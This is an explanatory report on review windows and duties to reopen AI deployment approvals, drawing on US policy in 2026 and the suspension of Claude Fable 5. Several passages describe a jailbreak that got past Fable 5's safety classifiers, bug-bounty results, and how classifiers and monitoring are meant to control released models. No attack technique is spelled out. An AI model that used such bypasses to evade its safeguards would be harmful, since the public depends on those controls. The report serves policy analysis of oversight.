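# Review deadlines and continuing duties to reopen AI deployment decisions

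## What would it mean for the approval of an AI system to become final?

A deployment decision is a decision to make an AI system available to certain users with certain safeguards, which limit what people can get the system to do, such as a filter on their requests. A developer can make the decision alone, or a public authority can make it, as a drug regulator does for medicines. The decision is based on what testers know about the system that day, but people keep learning about it afterwards, such as when users discover abilities that the tests missed, a safeguard fails, or someone does damage with the system.

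The approval of an AI system becomes final when nobody can contest it any longer, or only on narrow grounds such as false information from the developer. A legislature can set a date after which the decision is closed, or leave it open to new evidence for as long as anyone uses the system. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. In 2026 one of them, Claude Fable 5 from the AI company Anthropic, went on general release, became unavailable and then returned.

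### What a release decides

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model and planned another version for selected biologists, each of which needed a separate judgement about users and safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, went to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. The version for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

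Much of the evidence for the general release concerned the classifiers. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a paid search for flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic went ahead without knowing whether that work would succeed. It considered a complete defence against universal jailbreaks probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

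Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a proposal for machine-readable operating licences, gives a formal version of what such a decision covers. He breaks a deployment down into six elements: the model (M), the data it learns from and works with (D), the actions open to it (A), the human oversight (H), the technical controls, including the means of shutting it down (C), and the intended use (U). In symbols:

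S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

An authority judges S for one jurisdiction at a time. It grants permission only if the deployment reaches a set threshold on each of five scores, so a good score for control cannot make up for poor record-keeping.

Final approval is difficult because the parts of the system that the letters stand for can change afterwards. Anthropic said at launch that it would keep refining its classifiers, which changes C. Customers connect a model to new tools, which changes A. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, count this among the main obstacles to regulating AI as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. They note that a molecule is stable, whereas later training or new surrounding software can alter a model's risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. If an authority's approval of the June version became final, someone would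 still have to decide whether it covered the July version.

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release a model, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary federal review but gives the government no authority to delay or block a release, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. In July 2026 the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Yet in June the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to its GPT-5.6 models, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, and OpenAI started with a small group of users. A government that acts by request makes no formal decision that could become final. To intervene later,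 it needs to make another request or use some other legal power.

### Four clocks

Debates about deadlines for AI releases often run together four periods that start at different moments and have different effects.

The review window is a fixed period before release in which a reviewer may examine the system. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), it lasts up to 30 days. If the reviewer's answer is supposed to count, the law also needs a default rule for when the window ends without one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework with a permissive default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it, and the developer could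 release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

Once a decision is made, objectors have a limited time to challenge it. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, gives them sixty days from official publication to challenge a rule in court. An exception in the U.S. Code (2015) allows petitions based solely on grounds that arise after the sixtieth day, if they are filed within sixty days of those grounds arising. North Carolina petitioned in December 2013 against a 2010 rule on fine-particle pollution, citing a January 2013 court decision as its new ground. The D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court that hears such cases, dismissed the petition as too late.

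An expiry date ends the permission itself. Saparning would print one on every certificate. If nobody acts before the expiry date, the developer loses its permission, whereas a developer keeps its permission for good if nobody acts before a challenge period ends. Expiry therefore forces a second look even if nobody has noticed a problem.

A continuing duty lasts as long as the system is in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two documents that call for monitoring after release: the generative AI profile of the US standards institute NIST and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Monitoring produces evidence, but whether that evidence changes a deployment decision depends on a further rule, which a regime that requires monitoring may lack.

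A legislature can set each of these time limits independently. It could give a reviewer ten days before release and keep the decision open indefinitely, or require a year of tests and make the decision final on the day of release. The American order has a short review window but no challenge period or expiry date, so nothing becomes final on the thirtieth day. Drug approval involves a long review and also stays open. Carpenter and Ezell call it "reversible at least in fact" because the regulator can later take a product off the market.

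### Who may reopen a decision, and who must

Someone with a power to reopen a decision may choose whether to reconsider it, while someone with a duty to reopen must reconsider it when stated evidence appears. The verbs in a text usually show which it creates, though one text can contain both. Saparning writes that an authority "can" revoke or suspend a certificate after a serious incident, which is a power. Elsewhere in the same proposal, suspension is automatic when a deployment's score drops below the legal threshold, so nobody chooses whether to suspend.

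A developer that runs a model on its own servers can in practice reopen a deployment decision, since it can change or cut off access at any time. It can also impose a duty on itself to do so through a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for severe risks and how it responds to the results. Such a duty lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how these frameworks change, describes a developer that had promised not to release any model it rated as high-risk. A later version of its framework allowed release if safeguards brought the risk down to moderate or lower. The company disclosed the change in its change log and did not need anyone's consent to make it.

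A regulator can have either a power or a duty to reopen an approval, but a duty needs someone, often a court, who can enforce it. Courts seldom start cases themselves, but they must answer a valid petition once a party files it. Outside parties, such as researchers or injured users, mostly have only a right to ask for a review, which is useful only if the recipient must reply. Saparning would go further and let insurers and infrastructure operators, as well as regulators, end an authorisation.

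### The five parts of a reopening rule

Any workable rule for reopening a decision must specify what starts the process, who decides, who must prove what, what happens to users in the meantime, and how the matter can end. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with released models, gives a scenario that illustrates most of these. A company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, which makes automated agents built on its model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government.

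| Part | What it settles | In the scenario of O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, measurement or date that starts the reconsideration | Press reports, which the company's security team follows |
| Decision-maker | Who reconsiders | The security team, after an emergency meeting with the company's head of information security |
| Burden of proof | Who must show that the system is safe or unsafe, and how strongly | Unstated |
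| Interim measure | What users can do during the inquiry | The old hourly limit returns, except for safety-critical customers on an approved list |
| Remedy | How the matter ends | The company identifies the abusers, adds restrictions and tracking, and lifts the limit after several months |

A company judging its own product can leave the burden of proof unstated, because its security team may act on suspicion. Leaving it unstated becomes a serious problem when one body halts another's product. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the US government's export controls on Fable 5 partly because the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

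Saparning lists four triggers for reopening an approval: a serious incident, evidence that turns out to be wrong or incomplete, a system that has changed beyond its approved scope, and a regulator's decision to raise the threshold. The last would let an authority reopen an approval because its own standards had risen, even if the model had not changed.

There are also remedies short of withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues sort remedies into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The first four leave most customers with a working product, which should make a decision-maker less reluctant to act early.

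### A dangerous capability in month seven

Suppose an authority reviews an invented model, Heron, for thirty days and approves it for general use with a filter on hacking requests. Heron goes on sale on 1 March. On 10 September, a university team shows that Heron can take over the control systems of water utilities when it runs inside a new agent program, software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. The filter misses the attack because each separate request looks harmless. Nobody misled the authority during its review, since the agent program did not exist then. O'Brien and colleagues warn that outside developers may find ways to make a model more capable after its release.

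Under the first regime, the decision closes 90 days after release, on 30 May, and only false information can reopen it. The university team is 103 days late. It can publish its findings and write to the authority, but the authority cannot reconsider. Heron's developer can still tighten the filter, and may well do so within days. If it declines, the authority has to look for another law that covers the danger or wait for the developer's next model. How final the approval is therefore depends largely on the exceptions. One like that in the Clean Air Act would change the outcome, because the September discovery would start a fresh 90 days, until 9 December.

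Under the second regime, review never closes, and the authority must open an inquiry when a trigger occurs. The university's demonstration is a trigger. As an interim measure, the authority orders the developer to restrict agent programs to vetted customers, while ordinary users keep the chat service. The developer bears the burden of proving that a new filter stops the attack. It does so in November, and full access resumes. If it had failed, the authority could have ordered withdrawal, the lasting removal of the model from use.

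If the second regime gave the authority a power to reopen the decision instead of a duty, the authority could read the university's report, decide that it had more urgent work, and break no rule. Heron would then stay on sale unchanged, as it might have under the first regime. Keeping a decision open indefinitely therefore protects people only if someone has to act on it or chooses to.

Both regimes also assume that the authority can still shut the system down. If the developer had published Heron's weights, the parameters needed to run it, anyone could have downloaded and run the model, and the authority could stop little more than the official service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a downloaded model as impossible to retract, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

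### The main positions

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the US Senate for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models. They did not specify in their letter how long an approval should last.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders.

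Opponents of approval regimes distrust the people who would run them. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. The institute considers this risk especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech.

The large developers have accepted outside checks voluntarily. OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gizmodo, *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*). In late September the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

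Others would never make approval final. Saparning treats permission as lasting only while the deployment meets its conditions, and regulators and insurers could end it. O'Brien and colleagues also want releases to remain correctable, but they would leave corrections mainly to developers, who would agree in advance on what would trigger a correction and who would decide.

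## What review windows exist for frontier models in the United States?

The federal review window for frontier models comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which provides for up to 30 days of government access before a model's first release to outsiders. Developers may decline to take part. The government has also delayed a release by asking, at a stage for which the order sets no time limit.

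### How ninety days became thirty

Government testing before release predates the order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The announcement did not specify how many days testing would last, and the agreements gave the institute no power to stop a release.

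The push for a fixed window came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 19 May the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on a planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information. Intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models before release. New Kerala (2026), citing CNN, reported that one draft gave the agencies 90 days, while some companies were pushing for about 14.

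President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. The version he signed twelve days later had a window of up to 30 days, much closer to the companies' figure than to the draft's. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. That argument is about the effect on developers and does not show how long a competent test takes.

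The 90-day window would probably have been voluntary. Reuters and EDUCAUSE both describe the draft as voluntary, although The Next Web calls the 90 days mandatory. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump had declined to sign, little can have changed except the number of days.

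### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the White House order sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days to do this, until 1 August.
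2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets and guard against theft.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early. One purpose is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool.

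The order's 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as a period before public release. General release comes later, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government one week would still be within the order's terms.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the order would provide no review window for it.

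The order has no default rule, because the reviewers have no decision to make when the window ends. Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The clause applies only to that section, however, and elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, as it did on 12 June against Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if reviewers kept a model for 45 days.

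Section 3 does not cover the period after release. It does not require developers to report new capabilities or resubmit a model after changing it, and it gives agencies no procedure for returning to a model they have seen. Other parts of the order address harm from AI that is already in use. One creates a clearinghouse to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and another directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. For the invented model Heron and its attack on water utilities, the order might lead to a software patch and a prosecution, but not to a new review.

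Critics have also objected to how much the order leaves to the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. It accepts that an extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window.

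### The GPT-5.6 release

The first prominent test of the government's framework came before it was finished. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave only a small group of partners access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

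It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

During the twelve days between the preview and the reported clearance, OpenAI was waiting to make GPT-5.6 generally available. Neither the order nor any published rule specified how long that wait could last or what would end it. The company had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and partners were already using GPT-5.6.

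### The framework nobody outside has read

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary arrangements with developers. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

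Officials chose to keep the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order does not classify the framework itself. An official told Axios that just because material is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

Much of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework restricts employees' access to the model during the 30 days and requires the model to be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for it. Axios could not establish who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could.

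According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models, whose weights anyone can download, after they are released. It is not known whether the framework allows reviewers to ask for more time or to test a closed model again after its release.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the previews, and that the coalition argued secrecy strengthened the largest companies. A company that does not know the rules cannot plan a release around them. It may also lose business, since early access is valuable and Hayes and colleagues say the criteria for receiving it are still undefined.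 The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

### Is it a licence?

The administration describes the system as voluntary, and no provision of the order makes it unlawful to release a model without a review. In July the White House also denied having approved or disapproved OpenAI's release.

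Critics on both left and right consider this description misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime and complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI complied with a request to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models on 12 June. The center infers that OpenAI had noticed what could happen to a company that refused, and it treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

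The inference is plausible because the government had just shown that it could cut off access to a rival's model, and any developer deciding whether to refuse a request would have to consider that. The timing alone doesn't prove it, though. OpenAI was seeking a closer working relationship with the government on testing and might have agreed anyway.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes the review process up to August as having no published criteria or defined timelines, and no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. A formal licensing system would at least have known rules, and its statute could give applicants a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. OpenAI's clearance in July came with no public terms, so the government was free to make a new request the next day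 and had no duty to look again if GPT-5.6 turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Its main worry is favouritism. It argues that under secret rules, an administration could name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's.

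### OpenAI's default rule

OpenAI proposed a more formal system in June, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, Congress would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

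OpenAI's blueprint would also have Congress set a deadline for each evaluation, but it does not specify how long. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This rule protects developers from being held up indefinitely by an unfinished evaluation. CAISI could not block a model even after completing an evaluation, so the public would mainly lose the findings CAISI could otherwise have published when the model went on sale. The blueprint does not require CAISI to finish a late evaluation after release, though such a requirement would recover much of that information without delaying the release.

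The Institute for Security and Technology treats this default as critical to the soundness of the whole plan. Developers could go ahead without waiting for results when CAISI was overloaded, so the requirement would be weakest when the most models needed testing. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes the full 30, and CAISI has the staff for two at a time. If five developers each submit a model on the same day, two models will have results on day 30 and the other three can go on sale without any.

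The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that Congress either fund CAISI in line with the number of models it has to evaluate or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, a single 30-day extension would let CAISI finish two more evaluations by day 60, but the fifth model would still be waiting. An extension therefore helps with a temporary rush but does little about a permanent shortage. The institute expects CAISI to lack people more than computing power, because it would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year.

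The institute also sees a legitimate purpose in denying CAISI a veto, which is to keep a single government censor from blocking a company's release. But it objects that, in the worst cases, a developer could ignore a published warning, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe could not undo the damage.

The blueprint offers more than the executive order for models already on sale. Congress would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and companies would report serious incidents and undergo annual audits. CAISI would therefore keep receiving evidence, but it would still have no power to reopen a release in response. Anthropic went further eight days later. According to the institute's summary, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

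### Outside auditors by 31 December

Since October the administration has added deadlines of a different kind. On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had begun work under a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

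On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six companies behind September's "morally binding" accord. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

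A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines also apply to companies, not individual models. A developer could release a new model in January before its auditor had examined anything, and none of the announced dates would trigger a later review of that model.

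## What happened when the US government reopened the release of Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department reopened that decision using export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. The executive order on frontier models was then ten days old, and the agencies had not yet set up the review it called for.

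### From release to return

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. According to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

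On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. The order took effect immediately. The 90-minute deadline applied to the earlier phone demand, though some accounts describe it as the time Anthropic had to obey the order.

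Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
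| 9 to 12 June | General public, with safeguards | A small group of security partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public, with a new classifier | The approved US institutions, with talks about adding others |

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, for example, a Canadian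 on a work visa in Seattle. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and breaking the order carried criminal and civil penalties, so the company cut off access for everyone.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

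Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing that risk. But the order applied worldwide, while the second ground concerns listed countries.

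It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet exports anything. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

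Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the department might reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, since foreign laboratories can train their own models on another model's answers (distillation). The essay finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology.

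No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### How serious was the flaw?

The public heard the government's case mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly used export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

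On the day of the order, an official gave another reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). That reason would apply to any model with such hacking skills, and repairing one safeguard would not have addressed it.

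Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a product on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the standard were applied across the industry.

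By 30 June Anthropic had reported that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. The company said every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from weaker models.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

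The government has published no analysis to compare with this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see how its work supported the order. CAISI may never publish its own account, because officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

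However, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the model too risky to release publicly without safeguards. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its filters, and officials who learned of a gap in them on Thursday night could reasonably wonder what else might get through. That concern justifies a quick inquiry more easily than it justifies 18 days without the model.

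### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's filters deliberately block some probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who gets just past the filter still gets help only with harmless tasks. The company calls this a safety margin and says Amazon's finding falls within it. Tightening the filter there mostly blocks requests from ordinary programmers. Anthropic didn't say how many more false alarms the new classifier produces, so outsiders can't weigh them against the added protection.

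*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company was more specific in its own announcement, where it promised government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised rapid notice of significant jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for government testing and research.

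In the letter that allowed Fable 5 to return, the department reserved the right to reopen the decision and bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented Legion against the government, but readers can accept its description of these gaps without taking Legion's side.

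Lutnick said on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The related executive order disclaims any licensing of new models.

### Measured against a reopening rule

In June the government improvised all five parts of a reopening rule. Officials had been uneasy for weeks before Amazon's report, which looks like the trigger. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos beyond a list the administration had approved, including to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Amazon's report may have been the occasion for an order that part of the government already wanted.

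There was also no published threshold for how severe a jailbreak had to be. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would score low on the first criterion. But the companies writing the scale have products that could be shut down, so a government would want its own view of how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action.

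Lutnick signed the order, and Kessler confirmed that it went through no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not require their sign-off. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, who could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether his department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

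Anthropic bore the burden of proof and had to satisfy officials before it could sell its product again. Nobody told the public what would satisfy them. In mid-June, the press reported that officials were insisting on guardrails that no one could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Two weeks later, officials accepted a filter that stops one technique nearly every time. Either they had relaxed their demand or it was never as strict as reported.

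Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the government offered it no hearing before a neutral body. A lawsuit was possible, but the only known one came from a customer. Negotiation ended the suspension, and Tom Brown, a senior Anthropic executive, met Lutnick in person as part of it.

The interim measure, an export licence requirement, was the harshest available. Such a requirement depends on who receives a product, so it was poorly suited to a fault in what the product would do. A temporary block on the affected kind of request would have fit the problem better, and Anthropic's new classifier eventually did much the same.

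### Would a 30-day review have caught it?

According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in the public bug bounty yielded two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific, fairly simple task. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions yielded none. Amazon's researchers then found their bypass within about two days of the release.

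Amazon's testers might therefore have found in a few days what the earlier testers might still have missed after another month. Amazon would be an obvious trusted partner under the executive order, but it would get access only after the government's 30 days. The order's hacking benchmark would have helped little, since it measures how well a model can hack, not how well its filters hold up.

Discovering the behaviour would not have settled the matter either. Anthropic considered it borderline and harmless, and a government tester who found it in May might have agreed. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew of the planned release and did not object. Another said in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had tested and approved Fable 5. If either is right, the government changed its mind in three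 days about a model it had already seen.

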